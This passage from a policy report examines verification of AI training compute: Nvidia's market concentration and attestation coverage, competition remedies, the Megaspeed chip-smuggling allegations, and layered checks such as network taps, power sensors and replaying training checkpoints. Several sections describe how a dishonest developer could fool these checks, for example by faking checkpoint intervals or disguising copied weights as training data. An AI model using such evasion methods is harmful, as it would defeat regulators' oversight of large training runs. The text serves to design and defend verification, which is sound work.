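The same concentration makes a failure more serious. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each year of breaking any one chipmaker's signing system. If one company made every chip, regulators would have a 2% chance of losing the ability to trust any chip's signature that year. If three companies each made a third of the chips and their systems failed independently, the chance that at least one would fail would be 5.9%, but the chance that all three would fail in the same year would be only one in 125,000.

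Having several suppliers instead of one makes partial failures more common and total failure very unlikely, but the average amount of compute affected stays the same. The benefit shrinks if the suppliers share a component, because one flaw could then affect them all. A developer that wanted to cheat could also buy whichever chips had the weakest protection, so regulators would need to set a minimum standard for every supplier.

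Dependence on one company also weakens a regulator's negotiating position. The Justice Department is investigating Nvidia, while BIS, the export regulator, may come to rely on Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence for its audits. If Nvidia refused to add a data field or raised its prices, BIS would need either a legal power to compel it or another source of the same information. A second supplier with comparable tools would make a refusal less damaging.

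Other governments have reasons to avoid this dependence. ARTICLE 19 and Open Markets Institute argued that the Run:ai deal would make the AI industry less resilient, and Open Markets Institute objected in particular to Europe's reliance on a single foreign supplier. China already has Huawei's chips and schedulers. If more countries built their own, each could inspect its own systems more easily, but under an international agreement they would have to reconcile several sets of records and signing keys. They might also reject evidence from chips designed by a rival country's company.

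### How much of the world's compute Nvidia's tools could cover

Three shares give a rough estimate of how much AI compute Nvidia could vouch for:

coverage = Nvidia's share of world AI compute × share of Nvidia's compute enrolled in Fleet Intelligence × share of enrolled compute that can attest

Sales figures are a poor guide to Nvidia's share of the world's AI compute, because Google, the largest owner of that compute, relies mainly on its own chips. PYMNTS gives Nvidia about 84% of the GPU market, and Notebookcheck cites a figure of 80% for AI chips in data centres. A reasonable assumption is that Nvidia's chips provide 60% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI puts the total at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, so Nvidia's share would be about 12 million.

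The second share is based on the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covered when Nvidia announced its new requirement for neoclouds. If half are Hopper chips equal to one H100 each, and half are Blackwell chips equal to 2.5 each, together they have the power of 175,000 H100s, or 1.5% of Nvidia's compute.

Only the Blackwell half can attest through Fleet Intelligence. Those chips are more powerful, so they provide 125,000 of the 175,000, or 71%. Multiplying the three shares gives 0.6% of the world's AI compute.

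The new requirement could raise this considerably. Epoch AI estimates that five large American companies owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, which leaves the equivalent of 5.8 million H100s for everyone else. The table is based on the assumptions that a third of that remainder consists of Nvidia chips at foreign neoclouds, and that chips that can attest provide 70% of compute in the second and third cases.

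| Case | Nvidia's share (assumed) | Enrolled | Able to attest | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence before the new requirement | 60% | 1.5% | 71% | 0.6% |
| Every foreign neocloud enrols | 60% | 16% | 70% | 7% |
| Every Nvidia customer enrols | 60% | 100% | 70% | 42% |
| Every customer enrols and older chips can attest too | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The first two results don't depend on the assumption that Nvidia's share is 60%. If its share were larger, the same enrolled chips would be a smaller fraction of it, and the two changes would cancel out. The last two results depend heavily on the assumption. If Nvidia's share were 80%, full enrolment would cover 56% of world compute, or 80% if older chips could attest.

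Nvidia's choice of which customers must enrol therefore has a much larger effect than its ownership of Slurm, which does not appear in the formula. Even full enrolment would leave out the chips Google designs for itself. The estimate also counts any chip that can prove it is genuine and has approved firmware, whatever job it is running. Adding a fourth factor for the share of attested compute whose signatures also identify the job would bring today's total close to zero.

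### Remedies and their effect on oversight

Competition authorities usually judge a remedy by its effect on rivals and customers. These remedies would also affect how much regulators can find out about a cluster.

#### Open interfaces

An authority could require Nvidia to publish and maintain the interface described earlier, through which any scheduler could link a job to a chip's signature. The same duty could cover the commands that show how chips are connected. The Commission cleared Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai partly because compatibility tools were widely available, and a duty to maintain them would make it more certain that they stay available.

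This would help regulators more than the other remedies because it would extend the same evidence to clusters that don't use Slurm. A common format would also save work if other chipmakers adopted it. Five chipmakers and ten regulators would then need 15 converters, one for each organisation, rather than as many as 50, one for each pair.

#### Independent stewardship of Slurm

Nvidia could give a foundation Slurm's name, its official code and the final say over changes to it, as Huawei did with Volcano. AMD would then no longer need a competitor's approval for its patches. A regulator could propose a reporting function to the foundation and hear objections from operators and several chipmakers at once.

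Nvidia would still employ the people who know Slurm best, and could decide what they worked on. The foundation would therefore need some maintainers of its own, paid for by other members. It could also be slower to add a function that a regulator wanted, since more organisations would have a say.

#### Non-discrimination duties

An authority could require Nvidia to treat rivals' hardware as it treats its own. To make compliance testable, Nvidia would publish the date it received each patch, the date it decided whether to accept it, and the reason for any refusal. It would also give other makers of schedulers technical documents for new chips at the same time as its own Slurm team.

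Regulators would benefit from having fewer gaps in the evidence. If Slurm began recording the measured utilisation of Nvidia's chips, AMD could add the same measurement for its own chips without an unexplained delay. It would be hard to tell whether Nvidia rejected a patch because the code was poor or because it came from AMD, so the authority would need engineers who could read the code.

The duty could also stop Nvidia's support staff from telling its sales staff about customers' plans. It should not prevent Nvidia from answering a lawful request from a regulator.

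#### Separation

The most drastic remedy would force Nvidia to sell SchedMD. A scheduler company that sold no chips would have little reason to favour Nvidia's, but it would lose early access to new Nvidia chips unless Nvidia also had to provide that access. The buyer might be a large cloud company, which would have its own reasons to influence what Slurm records about its data centres.

If Nvidia sold its scheduling software, it would keep its signing keys, so the sale would have almost no effect on attestation, location checks or limits on the chip. It might also delay linking job records to chip signatures. A sale is therefore a poor first choice for oversight, though it could serve as a penalty if Nvidia repeatedly broke a non-discrimination duty.

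The Commission has no conditions on the Run:ai deal to enforce, so imposing any of these remedies in Europe would require a new case or a new law. Large customers could act sooner through their contracts. For example, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which planned to buy Slurm support directly from SchedMD, could ask for published patch dates and an open interface.

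## Conflicts of interest at the chipmaker and checks that do not depend on it

Even with more competition among chipmakers, a chipmaker that reports a customer for misusing its chips will probably lose that customer. Nvidia earns money when foreign neoclouds buy its GPUs, and it now also supplies the tool they must use to show where those GPUs are.

### The incentive to look away

Suppose a customer orders $800 million of chips, and half of that is profit for the chipmaker. If the chipmaker suspects that the customer will smuggle the chips but sees only a 10% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion to make refusing the order more profitable. The incentive to accept the order is weaker when chips are scarce, because the chipmaker can sell the same chips to someone else.

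The Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about this conflict on 3 December 2026. The chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether the country could entrust such companies with its most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Nvidia also has views on the rules it would help enforce. Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Huang argued American companies should be able to sell older generations of chips abroad if the government allows it. A company with that view, even if it holds it in good faith, can be a poor choice to decide how strictly to enforce a ban.

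Even so, there is a strong case for giving the chipmaker much of the work. It knows its hardware better than any regulator. It can also reach places that American officials can't easily enter. When agents from BIS, the export regulator, wanted to inspect Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, they went with Singaporean law enforcement. Nvidia could send staff to Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia because it was a supplier.

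The chipmaker also has a lot to lose from a smuggling scandal, which can cost it far more than one order is worth. It needs the government's permission to export its best chips to many countries, and employees who knowingly help smugglers can face criminal charges. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) reported in November that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations of alleged chip smuggling. Governments already require banks to report suspicious payments by their own customers, so a financial interest in the customer doesn't disqualify a company from reporting.

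Bank regulators can inspect a bank's files and punish it for failing to report. The Chip Security Act would create a similar duty to report failed location checks, but Congress has not passed it. Until it does, outsiders may not learn about a warning that a chipmaker keeps to itself.

### Two answers about chip tracking

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the idea of tracking chips with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did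 not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

Foster wants the bill to pass, so he has a reason to stress that conversation. Both statements could also be sincere. The association represents many companies, some of which may have no tracking tool, and a method that works on new chips may not work on old ones. But Nvidia had announced the tool that became Fleet Intelligence three months before the association objected, and eight months afterwards it required foreign neoclouds to use it. A legislator who relied on the association would have underestimated what the largest chipmaker could do.

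A regulator could ask Nvidia for a demonstration instead of an opinion. Nvidia could lend it 100 GPUs in several countries, and the regulator's engineers could time the chips' replies and count the failures. A demonstration will matter more if Foster introduces the stricter bill he plans for the new year, which would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Only Nvidia can sign the firmware for such a licensing system on its chips, so legislators will again depend on Nvidia to tell them what is possible.

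### The Megaspeed case

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible breaches of export rules, after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, and BIS agents visited the company the same month. The Commerce and Justice Departments say the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

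Huang told the senators under oath that Nvidia's staff had visited Megaspeed's data centres and found no evidence of diversion, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026). However, the staff got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want them to look inside some boxes of chips not yet installed. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, stopped shipments when he heard about this, and Huang found out later.

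Nvidia's staff noticed a warning sign and the company acted on it, which supports the case for using the chipmaker's reach. But the government had become suspicious first, and Nvidia's listing came only after investigators had asked for its records.

Bloomberg has since published findings that conflict with parts of Nvidia's account. Stanciuc (2026) summarises them in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, an article for The Next Web, which has not verified them independently.

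| Question | Nvidia's account | What Bloomberg reported |
|---|---|---|
| Did supplies to Megaspeed stop? | Nvidia banned all sales and shipments in June 2025, though the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send parts and replacements | Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025 |
| How many chips did Megaspeed have? | Nvidia gave US officials a count of those sold through hardware partners | The count was 50,000 too low |
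| Where were they? | Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators | Two of the eight said they had no Megaspeed hardware |

None of this, including the imports into Malaysia, proves that chips reached China. The GB300s may have come from a server maker or reseller rather than from Nvidia. Nvidia told Bloomberg in November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything in the right place, and that officials had told it there was no need to cut Megaspeed off. In December it said it had checked more warehouses, but did not say how many chips it had found there. Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired a US law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs.

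If Bloomberg's figure is right, an error of 50,000 chips is serious whatever caused it. Fleet Intelligence covered only twice that many GPUs a year later. If all 50,000 were H100s running at 40% utilisation, they could perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's main threshold, in about six days.

The New York Times reported separate allegations that Nvidia influenced the investigation, as cited in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). The newspaper's account comes mostly from unnamed officials, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The officials said Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly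 by the book".

As of 1 December 2026, there were no public charges or court filings in the case. On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

The public can't yet tell which account of the investigation is right. But an agency that needs a company's records and engineers has a reason to stay on good terms with it. If officials had to log every contact with a chipmaker about an open case, Congress could check for undue influence.

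Bloomberg found the discrepancies without any access to the chips, by comparing Nvidia's statements with customs records and asking data-centre operators what they had. BIS could do the same routinely for every large buyer.

### Nvidia's new committee and posts

On 17 November, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security and export controls. It has three members, will meet at least once a quarter, and will hire outside experts in law, national security and trade. Nvidia's existing national security and trade compliance teams will report directly to the committee, as well as to the chief executive.

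Nvidia announced two new senior posts on 30 November. A chief compliance officer will report to both the chief executive and the board, and the company was considering outside candidates. A vice president for global intelligence will report to the chief executive, as will the existing chief security officer.

The direct line to the board is the most useful of these changes. A compliance officer who reported only to the chief executive could not raise concerns with anyone higher if the chief executive favoured a doubtful sale. Huang had an undisclosed relationship with a Megaspeed executive, and told senators that he had not volunteered the matter to the board. Staff who vet a customer need to know about such a connection and be able to report it to the board.

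However, everyone in this arrangement works for Nvidia or its board. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang promised to share information with the government. Without a legal duty, Nvidia would still decide what to share and when.

Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also gave the committee a good reason for checks by other organisations. He said that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He said he believed that smugglers were diverting chips after Nvidia had sold them to computer makers, and that some customers and countries might not accept Fleet Intelligence. When a senator asked about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips, he replied that the end users were "not my customers".

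Huang said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. Even if this is true, it doesn't show how thoroughly Nvidia investigated its customers, and a company that investigated less would find it easier to say the same thing.

BIS therefore has good reason to demand Nvidia's evidence, but it shouldn't rely on that evidence alone.

### Six layers of verification

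The 2025 scheme by Baker and colleagues assumes a harder case, in which the operator, the chipmaker and their government may all be working together to deceive the verifier. It covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. The verifier has to establish that:

- developers describe their declared work accurately
- that work follows the rules
- known data centres did no other large-scale work
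- nobody has a large hidden cluster

Each of the six layers could in principle cover all four points, so a failure in one would leave the others in place.

| Layer | What it observes | Whose hardware the verifier trusts | Readiness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Code, data and computation | The chips under inspection, and so their designer | Basic versions are common, but probably not secure enough | Possibly replacing millions of chips |
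| Network taps | Data that passes between chips or servers | Taps that both sides have examined | Needs research, and the best version needs new hardware | Up to one tap per chip, plus computers for analysis |
| Power and other physical sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Sensors that both sides have examined, and separate chips for repeating work | Needs research | Up to one sensor per chip, plus a trusted cluster |
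| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | None | Could start soon | Low, apart from protecting and rewarding staff |
| Interviews | What employees reveal when questioned | None | Could start soon | Low |
| National intelligence | Anything an intelligence agency can find | The agency's own | Already exists | Builds on existing agencies, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

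The chip's security features give the most detailed view of what the chip did, because every other method relies on inference from outside the chip. They also depend most on the chipmaker. Baker and colleagues report that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and that Nvidia had no programme to reward people who found flaws. Chipmakers also have a commercial reason to put speed and early release ahead of security.

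The next two layers avoid this by putting the checks in a separate device. Its makers can design it for security alone, and operators can add it to an existing cluster.

### Network taps

A tap copies some of the data that passes through a connection, which gives a verifier its own evidence about which chips are working together. The traffic analysis described earlier relied instead on switch records that an operator could alter.

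The best place for a tap is between individual chips, but the connections there carry terabytes a second. Nvidia's version, NVLink, is proprietary, and the memory comes in the same package as the chip. Connections between servers are easier to tap because they carry roughly 100 GB a second and their designs are more open, but a tap there misses everything that happens inside a server.

Even at that speed, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The taps in a cluster of 1,000 servers would together receive 100 TB a second. If they kept a random sample of one part in 10,000, the verifier would still have to store 864 TB a day.

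In the procedure that Baker and colleagues outline, the sample would include some of the kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU. The verifier would run a random selection of these on trusted hardware to check that each instruction does what the documentation describes. It would then compare the kernels and data with the code that the developer declared. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to make this comparison.

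Taps also conflict with confidential computing, which encrypts data as it moves between chips. If the hardware allows it, the developer could give the key to a protected computer that analyses the sample, but this requires the chipmaker's help. The developer could also turn encryption off, but this removes a protection that customers may want.

### Power sensors and compute accounting

Researchers have tested parts of the third layer, but the experiments described earlier, with Gargiulo and Kulp's power probe and Kimpson's current monitor, each used a single GPU. A verifier also needs to know whether the declared work accounts for everything that ran on a whole cluster.

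Baker and colleagues describe three ways to find out. The simplest is to assume that the developer used its chips efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × efficient utilisation)

A cluster of 10,000 H100s running for 30 days provides 7.2 million chip-hours. If the developer declares one training run of 10²⁵ FLOP and the verifier assumes 45% utilisation, the run accounts for 6.2 million chip-hours and leaves nearly 1 million unexplained. That would be enough for a secret run of about 1.5×10²⁴ FLOP.

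But an honest developer whose chips averaged 39% would produce the same figures. The verifier could help that developer improve its code, or accept a margin of error within which a dishonest developer could hide some work. A dishonest developer could also declare a wasteful program full of unnecessary calculations, skip them, and use the time for something else.

The second method estimates the number of operations from the electricity the chips used. This requires knowing how much energy each operation takes, which depends on the number format, memory traffic, clock speed and temperature. Meta found that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. The verifier also has to allow for calculations that a training program repeats to save memory.

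The third method compares the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern that the declared work should produce, as Kimpson's monitor does. It would be a useful check on the first method, because making the code more efficient might also change the pattern. A developer might still find a way to finish the work in fewer chip-hours while imitating the expected pattern.

More precise monitoring requires more sensors. A cluster of 8,000 GPUs would need 8,000 sensors at one per chip, but only 112 at one per rack of 72. Rack sensors could miss someone who cheated using only a few chips in each rack.

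### Repeating a sample of the work

Sensors can show that a cluster was busy but not that the developer described the model and data truthfully. To check the description, a verifier can repeat part of the training on its own chips. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. The verifier chooses pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, resumes training from the first in each pair with the declared code and data, and compares the result with the second.

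Suppose there are 1,000 intervals, and the developer has faked 5% of them. A verifier that repeats 60 at random has about a 95% chance of picking at least one fake. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, repeating 60 intervals would take 6×10²³ FLOP, or about two and a half weeks on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation.

Random sampling is much worse at finding a single false interval. For example, a developer could train two models and present the first half of one run and the second half of the other as one continuous run. Only the interval where the halves join would be false, so repeating 60 of 1,000 intervals would give a 6% chance of finding it. The verifier would also need a test that takes little enough compute to run on every interval, such as checking for an abrupt jump in the model's weights.

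Repeating the training and getting the same result doesn't prove that the developer originally trained the model that way. A dishonest developer could write "training" code that copies finished weights out of a disguised data file, and the verifier would get the same result by running it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring random starting weights and a random order for the data, then testing whether each checkpoint remembers the examples it saw most recently. Experiments on these defences have been limited. The random order also doesn't suit reinforcement learning, because the model generates new data as it trains.

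#### A cluster that both sides can trust

The developer won't want to give its model to the verifier, and the verifier can't trust the developer's machines. They could share a building with an inner and an outer area. The verifier would supply and guard the computers in the inner area. The developer would control the outer area, search people as they left, block radio signals and limit how much information could get out. If the only output was "pass" or "fail", the verifier would learn very little about the model.

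The two sides would have to agree in advance on how much the results may differ, because chips can produce slightly different answers when they repeat a calculation, and different models of chip can vary more. Results are easier to compare if the verifier uses the same kind of chip as the developer, but the check is then exposed again to any fault or backdoor the chipmaker put in that chip. The verifier could reduce this risk by pairing those chips with processors and network cards from suppliers it trusts.

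### Inspecting buildings and questioning staff

Inspectors can check a large inventory by examining a small random sample. If an operator claims to have 100,000 chips and 1,000 are missing, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. The inspectors must choose the sample themselves, and each chip needs an identity that is hard to copy so that the operator can't show them the same chip twice.

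Inspectors also need the right to look. Nvidia's staff couldn't make Megaspeed open its boxes, so a refusal could only make them more suspicious. Nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and an agreement on AI could make the refusal itself a violation. Tamper-evident cameras could monitor the chips between visits, and checks during construction could rule out hidden rooms.

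Inspectors can't visit a building they don't know about. Baker and colleagues propose tracking samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed, so that a large number could not be diverted to a secret cluster unnoticed. Satellite images could reveal more suspicious sites to inspect, but might miss a data centre underground or inside an ordinary warehouse.

#### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

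Secret projects need staff, who could report them. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors respectively, not counting many of the staff who built and ran the data centres. A whistleblower programme could show employees some of their company's declarations and give each of them regular private meetings with a verifier. Everyone would attend, so a meeting wouldn't reveal who had reported something. Verifiers could also look for contradictions between employees' accounts.

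Checks that rely on witnesses require no help from the chipmaker and can expose its misconduct. Changing a chip's design usually requires several people's approval, so inserting a backdoor would create potential witnesses. A government could weaken these checks by choosing a small, loyal team and watching it closely. AI could make this easier by reducing the number of engineers a project needs.

Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But an intelligence agency may be unwilling to reveal how it knows something, and countries without strong agencies would have to trust the countries that do have them.

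### Why rival states can't rely on one country's chipmaker

If the United States and China agreed to limit training runs and used Nvidia's signatures as proof, China would have to trust a company that must obey American law. China might fear that the US government would order Nvidia to approve firmware that undercounted the work of American data centres. If each country used its own chipmaker instead, China would still rely on keys held by an American company to check American chips, and the United States would rely on keys held by Huawei to check Chinese ones.

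An open design would let both countries examine the same plans. The best candidate is a small separate device such as a tap, because a modern AI chip is much too complicated to examine fully. Some open-source hypervisors, the programs that keep virtual machines apart, have tens of thousands of lines of code, compared with millions in Linux, so experts have a better chance of checking them completely.

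Each country would also have to confirm that the factory followed the plans. It could pick devices at random from a batch, remove their chips' layers and photograph each one under an electron microscope. Advanced chips can have up to 100 layers, but a laboratory could work faster by examining different layers on separate copies. These tests destroy the devices, so the country would have to trust that the remaining ones were the same. If it chose its sample after production, the manufacturer couldn't have known which devices to leave unaltered.

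Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to revoke the chipmaker's authority to approve firmware and give it to a verifier that both sides have chosen. If the signing keys were shared so that every update needed both countries' signatures, neither could secretly weaken the device, but security fixes would take longer. Shared keys also wouldn't remove a backdoor already built into the hardware.

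Each side would also worry that the other could use the devices for spying or sabotage. The two sides could reduce this risk by disconnecting the devices from the internet and limiting how much data inspectors took away.

Little money had gone into this work when Baker and colleagues wrote. They list $4.1 million in 2024 grants for flexHEG, the proposed guarantee hardware, and an expected $2–10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025. At the price implied by the Megaspeed import records, the upper total would buy about 310 GB300 chips.

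### What the chipmaker still has to supply

Independent devices reduce the need for the chipmaker's help without removing it. A verifier has some substitute for everything the chipmaker could withhold, but most are slower or less accurate:

| What the verifier needs | Why | If the chipmaker refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed and energy use | To convert chip-hours or electricity into FLOP | Compare the chip with a known model, or examine its layers |
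| Reference values for firmware | To recognise approved firmware | The two sides could simulate a start-up together in a protected environment and record the measurements |
| Specifications for NVLink and other connections | To build taps between chips | Tap the connections between servers and see less |
| Chips and drivers of the same type | To repeat a developer's work | Convert the code to run on other chips |
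| Sales records | To know how many chips a customer should have | Combine customs data with records from server makers and data-centre operators |

Simulating a whole AI chip in software is not a practical way to repeat a large sample of the work. One expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times.

The verifier needs most of this information only once for each type of chip, so a law could require chipmakers to hand it over before they start selling the chip. A chipmaker would then have less opportunity to protect a particular customer, because it wouldn't yet know which clusters the verifier would inspect. But if BIS requested sales records for a single buyer, the chipmaker would learn that BIS suspects that buyer. BIS could avoid this by collecting records for all large buyers every quarter.
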